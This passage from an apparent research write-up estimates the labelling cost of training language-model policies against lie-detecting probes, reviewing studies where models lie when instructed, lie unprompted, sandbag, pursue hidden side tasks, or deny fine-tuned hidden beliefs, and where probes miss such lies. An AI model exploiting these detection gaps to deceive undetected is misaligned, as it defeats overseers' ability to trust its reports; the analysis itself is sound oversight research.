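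SOLiD's clear advantage in case B under this stricter test depends on the correct figure of 12% for caught lies. With the misprinted 5%, the required catch rate would be 33.9% and random checking would need 40,712 labels, only 32 more than SOLiD uses, instead of about 45,300.

The stricter test also raises the share of flags that need review from 42% to 47%. At 42%, the labellers would still prefer the lie in about 53% of pairs. The total number of labels becomes about 28,900 in case A, 35,000 in case B and 10,100 in case C, all well below 45,300.

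The reward model determines which test applies. Cundy and Gleave also trained a version that learned the rewards themselves and scored each response by its expected reward. If that model could not distinguish caught lies from uncaught ones, the limit would be one third, as in the test of average rewards.

### Labels for setting the threshold

Cundy and Gleave could not set a TPR below about 50% to 60% using their 325 held-out validation prompts, because at that level the detector already raised no false alarms on the validation examples. On the much larger training set, a TPR of 50% corresponded to an FPR of about 0.1%. They estimate that choosing among such strict thresholds would take thousands of examples.

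*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the smallest number of truthful examples that can guarantee an FPR below a limit α with probability 1 − δ:

n_min = log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up.

If the true false positive rate (FPR) were above α, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n truthful examples would be less than (1 − α)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher than 5% therefore takes at least 59 truthful examples, while 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. A set of 325 is barely enough to show this for 1%, and only if the threshold is above the score of every truthful example in the set. At that threshold, Cundy and Gleave's detector would catch about 50% to 60% of lies, compared with 91% when the actual FPR is 1%.

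For an FPR of 0.1%, 325 examples give only about 28% confidence. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, explain why choosing a better threshold does not solve this problem. They study false negatives, but the same logic applies to false alarms. When the target error rate is below one over the number of examples, the threshold has to lie beyond every observed score, and the usual guarantees become uninformative. Their alternative is to estimate how quickly scores become rarer toward the extreme and extrapolate. This requires an assumption about the distribution's shape that, they note, some common distributions do not satisfy.

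In cases B and C, these truthful examples need no extra labels because the search already produces more truthful responses than the detector needs for training. It produces 27,000 in case B and 2,700 in case C.

The lies in the validation set take the most labels to collect. Estimating a TPR of 80% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 lies. Finding that many takes 2,500 labels at a lie rate of 10%, nearly as many as the whole search in case C, and 25,000 at a lie rate of 1%. A developer who held out only 30 lies would know the TPR to within about 14 points, enough to show that it exceeds one third but not that it exceeds 70%.

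### Labels for finding missed lies

Reviewing flags shows how many of them were correct, but not how many lies the detector missed. To estimate that, the developer also has to label some unflagged responses. In case B, 2,400 of the 109,320 unflagged responses (about 2.2%) are lies, so finding 100 of them takes roughly 4,560 labels. From those 100, the developer could estimate that the TPR was between about 77% and 83%. Finding 100 missed lies would take about 4,400 labels in case C but only 600 in case A, where lies are common.

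When lies are rare, measuring precisely how many a detector misses can take more labels than random checking. At a lie rate of 1%, the 300-lie detector misses 240 lies among 113,100 unflagged responses, and finding 100 of them would take about 47,000 labels.

A serious failure takes far fewer labels to notice. Suppose the detector in case B flags the expected 9,600 lies, but these are only a third of the total. About 18% of the unflagged responses would then be lies instead of 2%, and labeling a sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal the difference.

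Hollinsworth and colleagues found a failure that such a sample could expose. They had two models generate lies for DolusChat prompts, usually by adding an instruction to deceive, but some lies appeared without one. The detector flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies for the model with 8 billion parameters and 2% for the one with 70 billion, far below the required third. Spontaneous lies made up about 9% and 4% of all the lies in the test data, so missing them had little effect on overall accuracy.

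Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle omissions or euphemisms, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. But because models tell these lies unprompted, they are a better guide to deployment than lies told on request.

Such a failure would not show up in the formula's total. If the TPR in case B fell to 9%, the total would drop from 40,680 labels to 32,160. SOLiD would then appear to need almost 8,000 fewer labels than random checking, even though the average reward for lying would have risen to 1.73.

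### Labels for retraining

The formula assumes that the developer trains the detector once. But the policy changes during its own training, so its later responses may differ from those used to train the detector. A second search as large as the first would add 6,000 labels in case A, 30,000 in case B and 3,000 in case C. If every flag is reviewed, case B would then need 70,680 labels, clearly more than auditing without the detector, while case C would need 21,000, still far fewer than without it.

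A change in the model's activations does not by itself require new labels, since the developer can run the old labelled responses through the new model and refit the probe. When Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the probe to the trained policy's activations, the measured rate of undetected deception did not change meaningfully. A change in the kind of response may require new labels. When the policy trains on its own responses, Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend training the detector on such responses too, because a detector trained on other models' writing raised many more false alarms.

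New kinds of lies are even harder to detect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie-detecting probes on replies from four language models that had been told to lie or to be truthful. With the most data and the most access to the models' activations, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind of lie but 0.67 on kinds missing from the training data. As more transcripts of the original kind were added, accuracy on the new kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined slightly, possibly because the probes were learning details specific to the lies in their training data.

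Retraining therefore has to include examples of the new lies, which may be much rarer than lies in general. If a new kind makes up a tenth of all lies and the lie rate is 10%, it appears in only 1% of responses. Finding 300 examples by random sampling would then take 30,000 labels. In case C, with every flag reviewed, this would turn a clear saving in labels into a net loss (48,000 labels against 40,000). The old detector could not shorten the search much if it did not detect the new lies.

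### An extended formula

These changes fit into one formula. Let k be the number of labels needed to find the training and validation lies, k = (n_train + n_val) / f. Let q be the catch rate the developer wants, m the number of missed lies to find by sampling unflagged responses, and r the number of times the developer repeats the search to retrain the detector. As long as k is less than q × n_total, SOLiD needs

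labels = (1 + r) × k + (g / TPR) × (q × n_total − k) + m × (1 − g) / ((1 − TPR) × f).

The first term covers every search. The second covers the reviews of flagged responses needed to reach the catch rate after the first search has caught some of the lies. The third covers the sample of unflagged responses. The table below uses 250 validation lies, 100 missed lies and the stricter catch rate of 38%, with totals rounded to the nearest hundred.

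| | SOLiD, no retraining | SOLiD, retrained once | Random checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 26,700 | 33,200 | 45,300 |
| Case B | 38,500 | 71,000 | 45,300 |
| Case C | 16,100 | 21,600 | 45,300 |

In case C, SOLiD still needs fewer labels than random checking under all the changes, and the developer could retrain the detector five times before random checking needed fewer. SOLiD would also need fewer if cheap labellers preferred lies only 59% of the time. By the test of average rewards, random checking would then need about 18,500 labels and SOLiD about 11,900, or 17,400 after one retraining.

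Random checking won in case A only because the developer reviewed every flag. With partial review, the detector wins even though half of all responses are lies. The result in case B is still sensitive to retraining, because SOLiD wins if the developer trains the detector once but loses by a wide margin if the developer has to train it twice.

Every detector considered here still has trouble when lies are very rare. Counting validation and missed lies raises the lowest lie rate at which the 300-lie detector is worth using from 0.9% to about 2.3%, even without retraining.

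In case C with one retraining, SOLiD would still beat random checking if the detector needed about 1,500 lies for training instead of 300, provided that it caught 80% of lies with an FPR of 5%.

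## Measurements of how many labelled lies a detector needs

By the original formula, without retraining, SOLiD saves labels in case C if the detector needs fewer than 2,500 training lies and catches 80% of lies at an FPR of 5%. Cundy and Gleave tested detectors trained on 300 examples and on roughly 3,000, but no sizes in between. Later studies measure accuracy at many training sizes, but for other kinds of lies or for behaviours other than lying.

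### The 3,000-example and 300-example detectors

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUC (also called AUROC), the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold loosens.

Cundy and Gleave used 3,250 examples for their main detector, including 325 to set its threshold. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the detector had an AUC of 0.993, meaning that it scored a truth as more likely to be a lie than an actual lie in about seven of every 1,000 pairs. As they raised the target false positive rate from zero to 25%, the share of lies it caught rose from about 35% to 99.8%. At a target of 0.1%, it caught 68% of lies but probably raised more false alarms than intended, since 325 examples are too few to set so strict a threshold.

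The only published point on the ROC curve for the 300-example detector is a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5%. We can estimate the rest of the curve by assuming that the scores of lies and truths follow two bell curves of equal width. For the larger detector, each published pair of error rates then gives an AUC of 0.994 or 0.995, close to the measured 0.993. For the smaller detector, which used a tenth of the examples, the estimated AUC is about 0.96. It would therefore rank a truth above a lie in about 40 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with seven for the larger detector.

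The same approximation suggests that the larger detector could catch 80% of lies at an FPR of 0.2% to 0.4%, compared with 1% in cases A and B. That would bring case B down from 40,680 labels to within about 150 of the 40,000 that random checking needs, so the two methods would still need about the same number of labels.

### Whether "300" means pairs, responses or lies

The training cost in case C depends on whether Cundy and Gleave's figure of 300 counts all labelled examples or only the lies. Their appendices refer to "300 examples", "300 labelled data points" and "300 samples", but their cost formula uses 300 as the number of lies.

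| Meaning of "300" | Lies to find | Search at a 10% lie rate | Search at a 1% lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lies, or 300 pairs with one lie each | 300 | 3,000 labels | 30,000 labels |
| 300 responses, half of them lies | 150 | 1,500 labels | 15,000 labels |

"Examples" most likely means pairs. The larger detector's 3,250 "labelled examples" are certainly pairs, because its share of DolusChat has 3,250 prompts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares the training data of published detectors, reports 129,776 responses in DolusChat, or 64,888 pairs, so the "65,000 examples" are pairs too. If the 300 are also pairs, the published total of 18,000 labels for case C is right.

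If they are responses, the total falls to 16,500. The difference matters more when lies are rare. At a lie rate of 1%, SOLiD would need 21,900 labels instead of 36,900, and the lowest lie rate at which this detector saves labels would drop from about 0.9% to 0.45%.

Under either reading, the detector learned from matched pairs, a lie and a truth in answer to the same prompt. Matching helps because the probe cannot use the topic to tell lies from truths. A developer who labels random responses would find lies and truths on different prompts, and might need more than 300 lies to reach the same accuracy. The extra truthful responses found in the search could partly make up for this, but Cundy and Gleave did not test it.

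### Other inputs and larger models

Cundy and Gleave also tried changing the detector's inputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Many features come with a short description of the text that activates them. Cundy and Gleave picked 1,598 features whose descriptions contained words such as "deceit" and fitted a logistic regression to those, hoping that the selection would help when labels were scarce.

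With 3,250 examples, the detector built on sparse autoencoder features had an AUC of 0.903, and with 300 it again did much worse than the ordinary probe. By the bell-curve approximation, a detector with an AUC of 0.903 has to flag about 16% of truthful responses to catch 80% of lies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly reports that, on average, these features did not improve probes in general when training data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

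With Cundy and Gleave's procedure, AUC rose with model size, from 0.981 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.989 for 3 billion, 0.993 for 8 billion and 0.995 for 70 billion. The rate of ranking errors therefore fell by about three quarters. Hollinsworth and colleagues found AUCs above 0.98 for all eleven models they tested on DolusChat. A larger model probably also needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, but neither team varied model size and the number of labels together.

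The kind of response made a larger difference than the number of labels. DolusChat's responses are short and come from commercial models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues had the policy's own starting model write the truthful and deceptive responses, the AUC was 0.94 with 2,668 examples for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 with 2,966 examples for the 70-billion-parameter model. With only 300 examples of DolusChat's tidier text, the detector's estimated AUC was 0.96, higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's 0.94.

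### Learning curves

A learning curve shows accuracy at many training sizes, so a developer can see where further labels stop being worth their cost. Goyal and colleagues measured one for lie detection by training probes on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts. In each transcript, a language model was told to be truthful or to deceive, then judged whether a statement was true. Using one layer of activations, the average AUC rose from 0.92 at 100 transcripts to 0.98 at 3,000. Using just the text and the probabilities the model gave its words, the AUC reached only 0.90 at 3,000 transcripts.

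Under the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 catches about 63% of lies at an FPR of 5%, and one with an AUC of 0.98 catches about 90%. A hundred transcripts would therefore be enough to make lying disadvantageous on average, but would leave the TPR below the 70% or so at which Cundy and Gleave's policies tended to become honest. These lies are also easy to detect, because the probes had to recognise false answers to simple factual questions, and the replies concern only about 450 statements per model, each with several transcripts. The test statements never appeared in training, but they came from the same collection.

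The most detailed learning curves are for behaviours other than lying. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations that language models had been prompted to write. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Checkervarty counted a probe as saturated once no further doubling of the data raised its AUC by more than 0.01. When the prompts described the test conversations in detail, the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 examples and most of the harmful-reply probes at 110 to 350. No instruction-following probe saturated below 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590.

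The reason is the number of separate kinds of example the concept covers. Within any single kind, about 7 to 11 examples were enough to achieve half of the possible improvement for all three concepts. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation also recognised the others, with an average AUC of 0.98, so a mixed set was about as efficient as a specialised one. For instruction-following, the average AUC was 0.80, and a mixed set had to be about five times as large as a specialised one.

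Detecting lies is probably more like detecting instruction failures than detecting high-stakes situations. Some of Checkervarty's instruction failures are close to lies, such as contradicting a document the user supplied or embellishing a story, and Goyal and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy on new kinds of lies. If so, a detector needs a modest number of examples of each kind of lie, and the total depends on how many kinds there are. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also supports this, since its truthfulness probes did about as well with 10 examples from each training dataset as with 800.

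But Checkervarty's training-set sizes understate the number of labels. Each probe also used a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations to decide when to stop training. A developer who had to pay for those labels would spend far more on them than on the roughly 80 training examples that were nearly enough for two of the concepts.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, trained probes on between 3,000 and about 153,000 of them, and tested whether the probes could detect AI agents secretly pursuing a side task. Accuracy was still rising at the largest size. Because the test differs from the training data, the results show how much more data helps a detector detect unfamiliar deception, a harder goal than the one in cases A to C.

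Studies more often test a detector at one training-set size than at several. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest. The AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. Probes can therefore be very accurate on familiar data, but a result at one training-set size doesn't show how few labels would have been enough.

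| Study | Target | Training examples | AUC on similar data | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | DolusChat lies | 300 and 3,250 | about 0.96 (estimated) and 0.993 | Two |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Lies the model wrote itself | 2,668 and 2,966 | 0.94 and 0.98 | One for each model |
| Goyal and colleagues | Instructed false answers | 100 to 3,000 | 0.92 to 0.98 | Learning curve |
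| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten deception datasets | 80% of each dataset | at least 0.993 on nine | One for each dataset |

### Instructing a model to lie

For every lie detector in this table, the researchers obtained lies by instructing models to deceive, having models write them, or taking them from existing datasets. The n_train / f term instead assumes that people label random responses until they find enough lies. The formula therefore combines the number of labels needed to find natural lies with an accuracy that Cundy and Gleave measured on lies written on request.

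A developer could use the same shortcuts to avoid most of the labelling needed for training. If the training lies needed no costly labels, SOLiD would need labels only for reviewing flags: 48,600 in case A, 10,680 in case B and 15,000 in case C. At a 10% lie rate, the more accurate detector would then need fewer labels in total, because its extra training lies would no longer add to the count. At a 1% lie rate, the 3,000-lie detector's total would fall from 302,148 labels to 2,148. These figures assume that the detector still catches 80% of the lies the model tells unprompted.

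The simplest shortcut is to label each response by the instruction that preceded it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, and Natarajan and colleagues describe how it works. The researcher gives the model a simple statement of fact as its response, once after a prompt to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the model's activations which prompt preceded the statement. The researcher leaves out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) so that the probe learns the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement is true.

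Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 facts per training set, without needing anyone to judge the responses. Cundy and Gleave report that the probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their test scenarios at a false positive rate of 1%.

Across 2,000 probes, Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of facts only 2.5%, so improving the prompt would help more than adding facts. They chose a prompt using 25 lies and 25 truths from each of three datasets. This prompt raised the average AUC over ten datasets modestly, from 0.689 to 0.721. Finding the 75 lies used to choose it would take only 750 labels by random labelling at a lie rate of 10%.

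### Eliciting pairs with a model as judge

Hollinsworth and colleagues give a fuller recipe, which produces complete lies in the model's own words.

1. The developer takes a DolusChat prompt and samples responses from the model. To obtain lies, the developer usually adds one of four instructions, such as a request to help test whether the user can recognise deception.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, reads each response with the original prompt, without the added instruction, and classifies it as truthful, deceptive or ambiguous.
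3. The developer discards refusals, unfinished responses and ambiguous ones.
4. If a prompt has not produced both a truthful and a deceptive response, the developer samples again, up to ten times, and then drops the prompt.

About 90% of prompts yielded a verified pair, so producing 3,000 pairs requires roughly 3,300 prompts. The developer replaces the 30,000 costly labels in case B with calls to a cheap model.

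The judge's mistakes then become training labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human labels. The larger GPT-4o, working from similar instructions, agreed with a human annotator 86% of the time (95% confidence interval 76% to 94%). Suppose the judge is wrong at random 14% of the time, and 90% of the responses written under an instruction to lie are lies. Then only about 2% of the accepted lies would be truths, because a response is accepted only if the verdict matches the instruction. If the model also lies 30% of the time without being told to, as one 8-billion-parameter model did under the stricter instructions, about 6.5% of the accepted truths would be lies.

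Retrying makes this problem worse on some prompts. If the model never lies on a given prompt, a judge with a 14% error rate has about an 80% chance of accepting at least one truthful response as a lie over eleven attempts. The judge's errors on one prompt are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but the prompts that take the most attempts still deserve the most suspicion.

Consistent errors are more serious than random ones. A judge that regularly accepts misleading omissions as truthful would train the detector to pass them too, and the policy could then earn the highest reward by leaving things out. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing the judge to count important omissions as deception. The approach works unusually well on DolusChat because the judge can check every response against the facts in the prompt. When a model judge cannot check responses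 this way, the same lies that fool a cheap labeller may fool it too.

The elicited lies may also differ from natural ones in ways unrelated to honesty. For the 70-billion-parameter model, deceptive responses averaged 242 tokens and truthful ones 291, so a probe could do better than chance by measuring length. More importantly, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction to lie. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each lie with the truthful response to the same prompt, detectors trained on the models' own responses ranked the instructed lies higher at least 90% of the time, but the unprompted lies only 61% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) likewise found that probes which did well on prompted lies were much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

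The recipe does produce some unprompted lies, which a developer could use to train the detector on both prompted and unprompted lies, but it is unclear how many. In their description of the recipe, Hollinsworth and colleagues say that 27% to 29% of deceptive responses are unprompted, but the shares are only 9% and 4% in the data they used to test the detectors.

### Writing lies to order

A developer can also have a language model write the lies, as Cundy and Gleave did for DolusChat. The developer knows which response is supposed to be false, so the label comes with the text.

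Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues built about three quarters of their dataset by a method that took even less work. They took existing conversations in which they already knew whether the answer was honest, and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" followed by "Yes" or "No". Each reply could then be labelled automatically as a truth or a lie. For most of the rest, they used instructions, pressure, deception games and transcripts in which the assistant had already behaved badly, which often led the model to lie in its next reply. They also included responses written by other models in those groups, so that a probe could not use authorship as a clue.

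They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than a 14% rate of disagreement would suggest. But they treated the judgments of another language model, Claude Fable 5, as correct, so the estimate would miss any error that both models make. They also describe the dataset as largely artificial.

Written lies share the weakness of elicited ones, possibly to a greater degree, because the model under test did not choose to tell them. They are most useful for covering many kinds of lie at low cost, and Checkervarty's results suggest that this coverage is the main need.

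### Searching for likely lies before labelling

If natural lies are necessary, a developer can still have people search for them instead of labelling examples at random. Attenberg and Provost, in *Why Label When You Can Search?* (2010), argued for this approach when one class is very rare.

A model judge could search for lies, with a trusted but costly reviewer checking each response it flags. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 86% of lies and 86% of truthful responses. At a lie rate of 10%, about 41% of the responses it flags are lies, so each confirmed lie takes about 2.5 of the reviewer's labels instead of ten. At 1%, each takes about 17 instead of 100, and finding 300 lies takes roughly 5,100 labels instead of 30,000. Saving more than about sixfold, the ratio of 86% to 14%, would require a judge that raises fewer false alarms. The reviewer keeps the judge's false alarms from being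 labelled as lies in the training data, but the lies the judge misses are never included.

Developers can also choose prompts that give the model a reason to lie. The 8-billion-parameter model lied without being told to on 23.5% to 30% of DolusChat prompts, so collecting 300 lies from it would take about 1,000 to 1,300 labels. These lies are closer than instructed ones to the lies the detector will be used to catch, though they come only from situations the developer thought to create.

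Even with these shortcuts, the developer needs to test the detector on natural lies, and finding each one by random sampling takes 1 / f labels. A rough test needs far fewer labels than a precise measurement of the TPR. Thirty natural lies take 300 labels at a lie rate of 10% and 3,000 at 1%. A detector with a TPR of 80% would flag about 24 of the thirty, while one that catches only 9% of such lies, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' did for the smaller model, would flag about three.

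## Transfer tests of false alarms and their cost in labels

Developers can also train a detector on lies that somebody else has labelled. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was fitted to, so the developer borrows the data rather than the probe. The developer downloads a public dataset, runs the text through the model and fits a probe to the resulting activations, without paying for costly labels. In case B this would remove 30,000 of the 40,680 labels.

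A probe that separates lies from truths in one dataset may raise more false alarms in another, because it may respond to features unrelated to lying. Standard SOLiD sends every false alarm to the costly labeller.

### Detectors trained on MASK and TrueFalseFacts

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two public datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples, of which 990 remained after filtering. Each gives the model a reason to deceive and pairs a true statement with a false one. In one example, the model plays a phone maker's customer service chatbot that knows of a battery defect, and a customer asks about it. TrueFalseFacts is much less like DolusChat, with 612 bare statements, half of them false, such as the claim that the daisy is the largest flower in the world.

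In their summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give false positive rates for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion, with each threshold set to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. They do not convert these rates into labels, so the table does, using the formula from case B with 120,000 responses, a lie rate of 10% and 3,000 training lies for the DolusChat detectors.

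| Model | Detector's training data | FPR | Labels to review flags | Total with training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 11,124 | 41,124 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 14,796 | 14,796 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 25,920 | 25,920 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 12,852 | 42,852 |
| Qwen | MASK, lower FPR | 43% | 57,240 | 57,240 |
| Qwen | MASK, higher FPR | 67% | 83,160 | 83,160 |

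Every detector in the table flags 10,800 lies, so the differences in review labels come entirely from false alarms. Random checking needs 40,000 labels.

For Llama, the borrowed detectors need far fewer labels than the one trained on DolusChat. The MASK detector raises about twelve times as many false alarms, but these add only 3,672 labels, while the developer avoids a search that takes 30,000. For Qwen, the borrowed detectors need far more labels than random checking. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms make SOLiD uneconomical when the detector's training data do not cover the task. Their warning holds for Qwen but is too strong for Llama once training labels are counted.

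The comparison is less favourable if a developer needs only 300 labelled lies. By the bell-curve approximation, the detector in case C would have an FPR of about 11% at a TPR of 90% and need about 26,100 labels, including training. That is about as many as the TrueFalseFacts detector needs and 11,000 more than the MASK detector needs. But the 300-example detector was for a smaller Llama model, and a detector for a larger one would probably do better.

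The tests of the two models also differed somewhat. The Llama detectors used all of MASK and read the activations after an added exchange in which the user asks whether the response was truthful and the model says yes. The Qwen detectors appear to have used two subsets of MASK, with 628 and 784 examples, and no added exchange. The missing exchange is unlikely to explain the high false alarm rates, since adding it made Qwen detectors slightly worse in other tests. The choice of examples did affect the rates, with many more false alarms on the subset in which models repeat a lie after a challenge than on the one in which they deny facts stated in the prompt. Most DolusChat lies also deny facts stated in the prompt.

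Smaller models and looser thresholds further increase the number of labels needed. With MASK data and a TPR of 99%, the detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged roughly half of all truthful responses, which would take about 66,000 labels to review. The policies trained with borrowed detectors were still about as honest as the others, particularly at high TPRs, so the main effect of the mismatch is that more labels are needed.

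### The break-even false positive rate

If training takes no labels and the developer reviews every flag, SOLiD needs fewer labels than random checking when

FPR < (q* − TPR × f) / (1 − f).

With a required catch rate of one third, a TPR of 90% and a lie rate of 10%, the limit on the false alarm rate is (0.333 − 0.09) / 0.9, or about 27%. Both borrowed Llama detectors have false alarm rates well below this limit, and both Qwen detectors are above it. The limit is 33% at a lie rate of 1% and 9% at a lie rate of 30%. Above a lie rate of 37%, no false alarm rate is low enough.

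A borrowed detector is most useful when lies are rare, which is when training a detector from scratch takes the most labels. At a lie rate of 1%, the MASK detector for Llama would need about 5,500 labels and the TrueFalseFacts detector about 17,700, compared with 36,900 for the 300-lie detector in case C.

The limit of 27% applies only if the developer reviews every flag. If the detector has a TPR of 90%, the developer can catch a third of the lies by reviewing a random 37% of the flags.

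| Detector | Every flag reviewed | 37% of flags reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MASK | 14,796 | 5,480 |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 25,920 | 9,600 |
| Qwen, MASK, FPR 43% | 57,240 | 21,200 |
| Qwen, MASK, FPR 67% | 83,160 | 30,800 |

Even the worst detector now needs fewer labels than random checking. With partial review and no labels counted for training, this holds for SOLiD whenever the FPR is below the TPR, meaning a flagged response is more likely than average to be a lie. As before, partial review leaves only a small margin of safety.

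### The model's own text and other models' text

A detector can also fail when the prompts are the same but a different model wrote the responses. DolusChat's responses come from commercial models, but a developer may want to label responses written by the policy's starting model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested all four combinations of training and test source, using lies elicited from the model for the "own text" conditions.

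| Text used to train the detector | Text used to train the policy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' | Other models' | Lowest for both the 8B and 70B models |
| Own | Own | Low for the 70B model up to a TPR of 90% |
| Own | Other models' | High for the 70B model |
| Other models' | Own | Highest for both; more than half of truthful responses for the 8B model at high TPRs |

At an FPR of 50% and a lie rate of 10%, false alarms alone would take 54,000 labels, so reviewing every flag would take more labels than random checking even if building the detector took none.

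Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in writing. The commercial models' responses are shorter and follow instructions more closely, so a probe can separate their lies from their truths using a pattern absent from the model's own, longer responses. The scaling of the activations may also have contributed. They standardised each activation separately for the detector trained on commercial models' text, but for the others they divided all activations by a single number, which they consider important when the training and test data differ. They do not report how the worst combination performs with that scaling.

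A developer can avoid this kind of mismatch fairly easily by eliciting lies from the model. But neither kind of detector is reliable on unprompted lies, and the one trained on other models' text is worse. It scored an unprompted lie above the truthful response to the same prompt only 54% of the time for the smaller model and 53% for the larger.

### Transfer to other kinds of lie

Most other transfer studies report AUC instead of the FPR at a fixed TPR. An FPR of 27% at a TPR of 90% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 under the bell-curve approximation. A developer who accepted a TPR of 80% could break even with an AUC of about 0.84. These limits are rough and assume a free detector, a lie rate of 10% and a review of every flag.

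*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested probes trained on one set of lies on three other datasets. Their AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 in two insider-trading scenarios and 0.606 in a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on data from each test scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they could use only 100 combinations of the activations. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the transferred probes weighted it incorrectly.

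A developer who knows what kind of lie to expect can choose training data that resembles it. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types of deception and trained a probe for each. On MASK questions about well-known facts, a well-matched probe raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. An AUC below 0.5 means that a detector tends to rank truths as more suspicious than lies. Across ten datasets, the average gain in AUC was 0.108. Even with an AUC of 0.697, a detector would flag about 70% of truthful responses to catch 90% of lies.

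Cooney measured transfer on many more models. One of the detectors was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, which Cooney applied to trivia answers from 31 models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters, using a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses to instructions. The system prompts gave the models many different reasons to lie.

Cooney reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of truths passed. Guessing scores 0.5, and doubling the score and subtracting one gives the gap between the TPR and the FPR. Scores tended to be higher on more capable models. As in the DolusChat tests, the probe did better on a Llama model than on a Qwen model. It scored 0.84 on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a gap of 68 percentage points, and 0.74 on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, a gap of 48 points. It scored 0.95 on a newer 27-billion-parameter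 Qwen model, so the weakness does not seem to extend to all Qwen models.

The probe did much worse on lies that came from training. Cooney fine-tuned two Qwen models to create 13 versions with a hidden belief or habit, which they mention in their private reasoning but deny when asked. For example, one version assumes the user is a woman but tells the user it has no information about their gender. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52, which means it flags lies only four percentage points more often than truthful responses. To catch a third of the lies, it would have to flag about 29% of truthful responses. That would take about 35,700 labels, barely fewer than random checking would take.

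Fine-tuning was not the only cause, because this probe could not detect the new kind of lie. It still did no better than chance when Cooney used instructions instead of fine-tuning to make a model hide what it knew about the user's gender. Another probe, trained on the model's answers to the question "did you lie?", could detect this kind of lie until fine-tuning changed the model. It scored 0.85 on the instructed version and a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models.

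Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) found similar failures on *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies that several models were instructed or trained to tell. According to Cooney, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a detector based on unrelated follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

However, some labels in *Liars' Bench* may be wrong. In one setting, models answer questions about dangerous subjects incorrectly, supposedly to avoid helping with harm. Cooney used another model to check which answers were correct, and its results differed from the dataset's labels on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If all those labels were wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. Errors on this scale would lower the scores considerably, but could not alone bring a good detector down to 0.5.

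### Larger and more varied training data

The most encouraging transfer results come from *Telling FIBS*, which used a much larger training set. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tested their probes, some of which read several layers and many tokens at once, on seven of Cooney's fine-tuned models and one of their own. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately fails at mathematics. The AUC for the mathematics model rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of its behaviour, so without one, the model may not have believed that it had a hidden goal when asked.

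The probe performed best on a model that secretly steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, catching 94% of its false denials at an FPR of 2%. A detector that accurate would need about 13,400 labels for the 120,000 responses in case B. Because the dataset is public, other developers would not have to label the training data.

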